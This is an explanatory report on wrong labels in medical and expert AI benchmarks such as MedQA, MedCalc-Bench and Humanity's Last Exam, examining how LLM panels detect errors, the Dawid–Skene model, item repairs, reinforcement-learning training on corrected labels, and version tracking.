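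A majority of the models agreed with the label on 11,310 items. An expert reviewed the other 1,416 and found 946 wrong labels. If all the labels that the models accepted were right, the original labels would be 92.6% accurate.

An annotator then reviewed 400 of the accepted labels. None of the 100 with a unanimous vote was wrong, but 12 of the 300 with a split vote were (4%). Split votes made up 59.2% of the accepted labels, so about 0.592 × 4%, or 2.4%, of all accepted labels were wrong. Counting these missed errors, about 268 in total, lowers the accuracy of the original labels to 90.5%. Scarinci and colleagues report that their panel detected 95.2% of the bad labels. With the missed errors included, the panel found at most about 946 of 1,214, or 78%.

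The panel could have missed more than the estimated 268 errors. Scarinci and colleagues assume that unanimous votes are never wrong, but finding no errors in 100 is consistent with an error rate as high as about 3%, or about 140 wrong labels. The real number could also be lower, because a second annotator, who saw neither the votes nor the first annotator's answers, found only 5 wrong labels in the same 400. By that count, the panel missed about 110 errors. Both annotators' counts are in doubt, however, because the paper also reports that they differed on only five items. If one rejected 12 labels and the other 5, they must have differed on at least seven.

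### The test-wide estimate for MedCalc-Bench

An appendix to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* extrapolates from the 50 items that physicians recomputed to all 1,047 test items. It estimates the average percentage error (sMAPE) of the original and new labels relative to the answers physicians would give.

For the 286 flagged items, Ye and colleagues used the averages from the 50 reviewed items, which were 72.7% for the original labels and 20.1% for the new ones. For the other 761, they assumed that every original label was exactly right, which favours the original labels. They also took the new label to be within 5% of the original. If two numbers differ by at most a fraction ε of the larger one, their sMAPE is at most 2ε / (2 − ε), which is 5.13% for ε = 0.05. The two averages are then:

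original labels: (286 × 72.7% + 761 × 0%) / 1,047 ≈ 19.8%

new labels: (286 × 20.1% + 761 × 5.13%) / 1,047 ≈ 9.3%

Ye and colleagues present the first figure as a minimum and the second as a maximum. But the re-audit produced confident new labels for only 887 items, so the two labels agreed on 887 − 286 = 601 items. The other 160 of the 761 are the deferred items, which have no new label that could be within 5% of the original.

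The maximum of 9.3% therefore doesn't hold. If the 160 missing labels had the largest possible sMAPE, 200%, the average for the new labels would be 39%. The minimum for the original labels still holds, because counting them as perfect on the deferred items can only lower their average error. A fairer comparison leaves out the deferred items and uses only the 887 items with both labels. On those, the same method gives about 23% for the original labels and at most 10% for the new ones, so the new labels still have the lower error.

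The new labels' lead over the original ones depends on the 50 reviewed items being typical of all 286. The team chose those items from a list that put the largest conflicts first, so the original labels are probably closer to the truth on the rest. If the original labels' average error on the flagged items were half as large and the new labels' error stayed the same, the original labels would be off by about 12% and the new ones by about 10%.

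The appendix also can't show how many wrong labels the re-audit missed, because it assumes that there were none.

| Group | Items | Recomputed by a physician | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 286 | 50 | 40 |
| Labels agree | 601 | 0 | Unknown |
| Deferred | 160 | 0 | Unknown |

If the 50 items were typical, about 229 of the flagged items would have a wrong original label. That is 22% of the test set, not counting any errors in the other two groups. Physicians could estimate those errors by recomputing the labels for a random sample from each group. If they checked 100 of the 601 agreeing labels this way and found no errors, that group would probably contain no more than about 18 errors. The deferred items need a separate sample because they are probably harder and may have many more errors.

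### The Dawid–Skene model

Some statistical methods are designed to estimate the missed errors without any physicians. The best known is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It uses only the checkers' verdicts to infer which items are faulty and how accurate each checker is.

Let π be the share of items that are faulty, aⱼ the chance that checker j flags a faulty item, and bⱼ the chance that it flags a sound one. Before anyone checks an item, the odds that it is faulty are π / (1 − π). A flag from checker j multiplies these odds by aⱼ / bⱼ, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − aⱼ) / (1 − bⱼ).

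Suppose 5% of items are faulty, and each of three checkers flags 80% of the faulty items and 10% of the sound ones. Each flag then multiplies the odds that an item is faulty by 8, and each pass divides them by 4.5. The probability that an item is faulty is 96% if all three checkers flag it, 43% if two do, and 0.06% if none do.

In practice, the team doesn't know a, b or π. The usual procedure is to start by treating the majority verdict on each item as the truth and calculating how often each checker matches it. The team then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is faulty, recalculates the rates from those probabilities, and repeats the two recalculations until the numbers stop changing. A checker that often disagrees with the others ends up with less influence.

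The method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. This is reasonable if the checkers' errors are independent given the item's true state, but models often share mistakes. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty, and the three checkers all flag the same 40 faulty items and 95 sound ones. Each checker matches the majority perfectly, so the method estimates that all three are perfect, that 135 items are faulty and that none was missed. In fact, the checkers missed 10 faulty items, and 95 of the 135 they flagged were sound.

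With three checkers, the data can't show whether their errors are independent. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent proportions. A statistical model that assumes independent errors also has seven unknowns, two rates for each checker and the share of faulty items, so it can usually match the data exactly even when the assumption is wrong.

Kohli tried the method on the panel of nine models. It was right on 70.7% of the items in the main dataset, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote (72.0%). On three other datasets, it ranged from 0.1 points worse than the majority vote to 0.8 points better. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy, which requires knowing some of the correct answers, raised the main result only to 72.2%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

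*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains why reweighting helps so little. A weighted vote with accurate weights is the best rule when errors are independent, but it can fall short when AI models share training data or fail in similar ways. More flexible statistical models can account for this dependence between errors.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they use similar models to assess diagnostic tests and no test is certain. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, two tests may err together because they measure the same substance in the blood, or because both miss mild cases. Ignoring this distorts estimates of how accurate the tests are and how common the disease is. To correct for it, the analyst has to know which tests are linked, ideally from understanding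 how they work. It is much harder to know in advance which language models are linked.

A benchmark team can still use the Dawid–Skene model to decide which items physicians should read first. But the team should estimate the number of missed errors from the random sample, because a physician who works blind can reject a label that every model accepted.

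## What corrected labels change in scores, training and later versions

Once physicians agree that an item is faulty, the benchmark team can delete it, correct its label, accept more than one answer, or make abstention the right answer. These repairs change a model's score by different amounts, and the last one can lower it.

### Four ways to repair a faulty item

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 10 of them faulty. Four have a wrong label, three have a second correct answer that the label omits, and three lack the information needed to answer. A model gets 81 of the 90 sound items right. On the four items with wrong labels, it gives the true answer three times and the labelled answer once. On the three with two correct answers, it gives the labelled answer once and the other answer twice. It guesses on the three unanswerable items and matches the label once.

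| Repair | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 of 100 | 84% |
| Delete all ten faulty items | 81 of 90 | 90% |
| Keep all items and correct the four wrong labels | 86 of 100 | 86% |
| Also accept the second good answers | 88 of 100 | 88% |
| Also make abstention right on the unanswerable items | 87 of 100 | 87% |

A second model gives the same answers as the first, except that it abstains on the three unanswerable items. On the original labels it scores 83%, one point below the first model. After all the repairs in the last row it scores 90%, three points above it. Deleting the faulty items instead gives both models 90% and hides the difference between them.

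Deleting an item is still the safest choice when nobody knows the right answer. *HLE-Verified* argues that a faulty item distorts comparisons between models, whereas losing a sound one only reduces coverage. This argument holds if the deleted items resemble the rest. If most of them contain long patient notes, the benchmark will test the ability to interpret such notes less than before.

Correcting a label keeps the item in the benchmark, but the new label can be wrong too. Of the 50 new labels that physicians checked in MedCalc-Bench, 13 may have been wrong. Accepting several answers is fair when physicians would defend each of them, but it makes guessing easier. If two of four options are accepted, a random guess earns a point half the time instead of a quarter. Accepting several answers can also reward outdated knowledge, since a model that knows only the old methadone conversion gets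 full credit if the benchmark accepts both the old and the new one.

Abstention works as a label only if the instructions explicitly allow the model to abstain. Even then, models may do it poorly. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", and accuracy fell by 8% to 38%. A team should also report separate scores for answerable and unanswerable items, because a model that always abstains would get every unanswerable item right.

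Sometimes the team can restore the original question instead. The study sites' revised wording would repair 12 of the 26 faulty MedQA items that Liu and colleagues found. The other 14 need a figure, so a text-only benchmark would have to drop them.

### Rescoring four models on MedCalc-Bench

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* measures how relabelling changed the scores of four leading models in February 2026. The models could search the web and run code, and they answered the 887 items for which the re-audit had produced a confident new label. Their answers scored 62.5%, 65.7%, 67.8% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones.

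The old and new labels conflicted on 286 of the 887 items, so switching to the new labels could raise a model's score by at most about 32 points. The physicians answered 50 of the contested items, and their answers matched the new label 27 more times than the old one. If those 50 were typical, someone who always gave the physicians' answer would gain about 17 points on the whole set, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 25.

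The measured gains fall within that range. Some of the gains could still be false credit, because Gemini 2.5 Pro made most of the new labels and the tested models may share some of its mistakes. The scores also exclude the 160 deferred items, so the models would likely score lower on the full test set.

### Training on the old and new labels

Developers also use benchmark labels to train models. In reinforcement learning, software compares a model's answer with the label and rewards a match. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely, including wrong answers that match a wrong label.

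Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the same 4,593 MedCalc-Bench training items in the same order. One copy earned its reward by matching the original labels, and the other by matching the new ones. All other settings were identical. The reward for each answer was:

reward = 0.1 × (answer is readable) + 0.9 × (answer matches the label)

Each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. The model wrote eight answers to each item. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each answer's reward. It then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

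The albumin item comes from the test set, but it shows how a wrong label would affect training. Suppose seven of the eight answers correctly abstain and one uses the haemoglobin level as albumin, giving −2.75. Under the original label, each abstention earns 0.1 and the mistake earns 1, for an average of about 0.21. The mistake is 0.79 above the average and each abstention is 0.11 below it, so training makes the mistake more likely. If the label is an abstention, the differences have the opposite signs and training makes the mistake less likely.

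Before training, the model scored 28% on the 50 items that physicians had recomputed. Over the last third of training, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% (95% confidence interval, 50.5% to 53.3%), and the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% (36.7% to 39.9%). The gap was 13.5 percentage points, with a reported interval of 10.6 to 16.6.

These intervals are too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from testing only 50 items. A score of 52% on 50 items has a margin of about 14 points either way, ten times the reported margin. Ye and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the intervals, but they tested a saved version (checkpoint) of each copy every five training steps. The intervals' width fits the variation among the 20 checkpoints from steps 205 to 300. The intervals therefore show that the gap was stable late in this training run, but not how much it would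 change with other items or another run.

Both copies answered the same 50 items, so the margin of error for the gap between their scores is smaller than it would be if they had answered different items, but it is probably still around 10 points either way. The new labels very likely helped, though by an uncertain amount.

Some of the gap may also come from learning when to abstain. The original labels include no abstentions, so the copy trained on them never earned more than 0.1 for abstaining. About 6% of the new training labels were abstentions, and the physicians seem to have abstained on 16 of the 50 test items. A gap of 13.5 points is about seven items, so the second copy could have gained all of it by learning when not to answer, which is a useful skill, without getting better at calculating scores.

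On the 887 items with confident new labels, the two copies scored 71.4% and 62.6%. The larger test reduces the uncertainty from the choice of items, but the same Gemini procedure produced both the training labels and nearly all the test labels. If Gemini always misapplied a scoring rule, the copy trained on its labels would learn the mistake and earn points for it in the test. Comparing the copies on the 601 items where the old and new labels agree would be fairer.

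Training on the new labels also gave better results in all nine combinations of settings that the team tried, so the advantage doesn't depend on one particular combination. However, the weakness in the test labels still applies to these comparisons.

The team also tested both copies on MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, whose labels came from other sources. The copy trained on the new labels scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher in all six comparisons, with an average advantage of 0.9 points (0.4 to 1.5). Each copy was trained only once, so chance in training could explain a difference that small. There was no sign that the new labels had made the model worse at other medical questions.

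### Correcting only the items a model missed

An audit that checks only a model's apparent mistakes can raise its score but never lower it. OpenAI's o1 scored 95.1% on MedQA (1,210 of 1,273 items). Liu and colleagues found that 26 of its 63 misses were on faulty items, and removing those items raises the score to 97.0% (1,210 of 1,247). Any faulty items on which o1 matched the label stay in the test and still count as correct.

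The effect on o1's score depends on whether the team deletes the unfit items or corrects their labels. The 2024 relabelling suggests that o1 may have matched the label on as many as 68 unfit items. If the team deleted those as well, o1 would score 1,142 of 1,179, or 96.9%, which is almost the same. If the team instead kept the 68 items and all of o1's answers to them were wrong under the corrected labels, its score would fall to 1,142 of 1,247, or 91.6%. This is an extreme case, since some of o1's answers would probably still match the corrected labels.

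One-sided correction also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose another model missed 63 items, as o1 did, but only 10 of them were among the 26 faulty ones. Removing the 26 would take away 10 of its misses and 16 of its matches, leaving 1,194 matches in 1,247 items, or 95.7%. o1 would then lead by 1.3 points only because the audit started from o1's mistakes.

To avoid this, a team can apply the same check to every item, or check a random sample of the items the model got right and estimate how many of its points come from faulty labels.

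### Choosing questions because models fail them

Wrong labels are especially common in benchmarks that keep only the questions models fail. A model that answers a mislabeled question correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks difficult and stays in the benchmark.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions, 11% of them in biology and medicine. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Question writers first tried each question on several models, including GPT-4o and o1. Free-text questions went on to human review only if every model failed, and multiple-choice questions only if at most one model answered correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts.

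If 5% of 70,000 attempted questions had wrong labels, and the models failed to match 95% of those labels, then 3,325 of the 13,000 questions that passed the difficulty test would have wrong labels, or 26%. The test alone would have made wrong labels about five times as common.

The human reviewers could have removed these errors, but the builders did not expect them to fully verify each solution. Writers also had a financial reason to find questions that models failed. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

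In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used human experts and its own software to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*. One example asks how long a pharmacist can use a single-dose glass ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The benchmark's label is one hour. FutureHouse reads the US pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring the contents of an ampoule to be used immediately, and an outside expert agreed.

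The benchmark's builders then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. After two rounds of checks and repairs, the builders estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

The builders' review used several experts and let each question's author reply. The builders argue that a reviewer can miss a decisive old paper, and that some answers come from unpublished laboratory experience. These are good reasons not to count every objection as an error, but authors have an interest in defending their questions, and an answer that only its author can confirm is a poor label. Both the 18% and the 29% are far above the 2.9% rate of label errors that physicians unanimously found in MedQA, though the three reviews used different definitions.

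FutureHouse published a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, in effect deleting the rest. A team at Alibaba instead tried to repair the benchmark. In *HLE-Verified*, the team kept 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. One revised medical item describes a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The team changed the labeled site of the damage from the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem, to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

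After relabelling, models' scores rose by 8 to 12 points on the whole benchmark and by 30 to 40 points on items with a revised question or answer. The ranking of the seven models stayed the same, except that the new labels separated two that had been tied.

The repaired items were also easier than the others. *HLE-Verified* reports that the repairs raised GPT-5.2's score from 14% to 52% on these items and from 33% to 43% overall, which implies a score of about 40% on the unchanged items. One likely reason is that wrong labels had made ordinary questions look hard enough to keep in the benchmark. Another is that models helped propose the repairs, so some new labels may favour the answers models tend to give, even though experts made the final decisions.

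A team that built a "hard" version of MedQA from the items a strong model misses would introduce the same selection effect. Physicians found about 7% of the whole test set unfit, but 41% of the items o1 missed were faulty.

### Keeping track of versions

A corrected benchmark helps only if researchers use it and report which version they used. Versions can quickly become confusing, as they did with MedCalc-Bench. Ye and colleagues audited version 1.0, the peer-reviewed release with 1,047 test items. In November 2025, the benchmark's creators posted versions 1.1 and 1.2, each as a replacement for the original. In December, they started another replacement, MedCalc-Bench-Verified, and were still revising it in January 2026. In their release notes, they mention corrected calculators and replaced patient notes but don't explain in detail how the labels and the choice of items changed.

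After a clinician's review, another team had advised removing 10.3% of the original test items. It treated the remaining labels as valid and reported results on 940 items. Even if all 107 omitted items were among the 286 that the re-audit flagged, the smaller test would still contain 179 flagged items, or 19% of its total. A published "MedCalc-Bench score" could therefore be based on the original 1,047 items, the 940, the 887 with confident new labels, or the 1,100 in version 1.2.

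In January 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without saying which version of the benchmark it had used. Ye and colleagues reran both models to find out which version that probably was.

| Model | Anthropic's report | Rerun on version 1.0 | Rerun on version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |

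Anthropic's figures are closer to the results on version 1.0, so the company probably used the original labels. The figures for Sonnet do not match closely, perhaps because the instructions or the method of reading the answers differed.

Part of Sonnet's 18-point rise between versions may come from easier items rather than better labels, because about 70% of the original test items and their labels changed in version 1.2. To separate the two effects, the creators could score the same model on the items both versions share, first with the old labels and then with the new ones.

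MedQA has the opposite problem. The study sites that supplied its questions have since corrected them, but the corrections never reached MedQA because no process connects the sites to the benchmark. Liu and colleagues call for version control and a way to pass on such corrections. If each item had a link to its source page, software could compare the wording every few months and send any differences to a reviewer.

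The team also needs a change log with an entry for each item, and *HLE-Verified* is a good example. For each revised item, it records whether the question, the worked solution or the answer changed, what kind of fault the reviewers found, and a short explanation. For each uncertain item, it records why the reviewers couldn't settle it and what kind of specialist could.

A medical benchmark's correction log should give the old and new labels, the guideline and its date, and the point in the patient's illness to which the answer applies. It should also name the models that checked the item, keep each physician's blind answer, and record why the team checked the item. If every entry in a MedQA log gave "missed by o1" as the reason, readers could see that the correction was one-sided.

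For the albumin item, the entry would give −2.75 as the old label, abstention as the new one and the mix-up with haemoglobin as the reason. The log should also list the calculator, so the team can find every other item affected by a mistake in its script. Similarly, when a physician's answer revealed that Gemini had repeatedly misapplied a scoring rule, Ye and colleagues corrected their own labels for other items that used the same rule. They published the labels from before and after this step, so other researchers can check or undo the changes.
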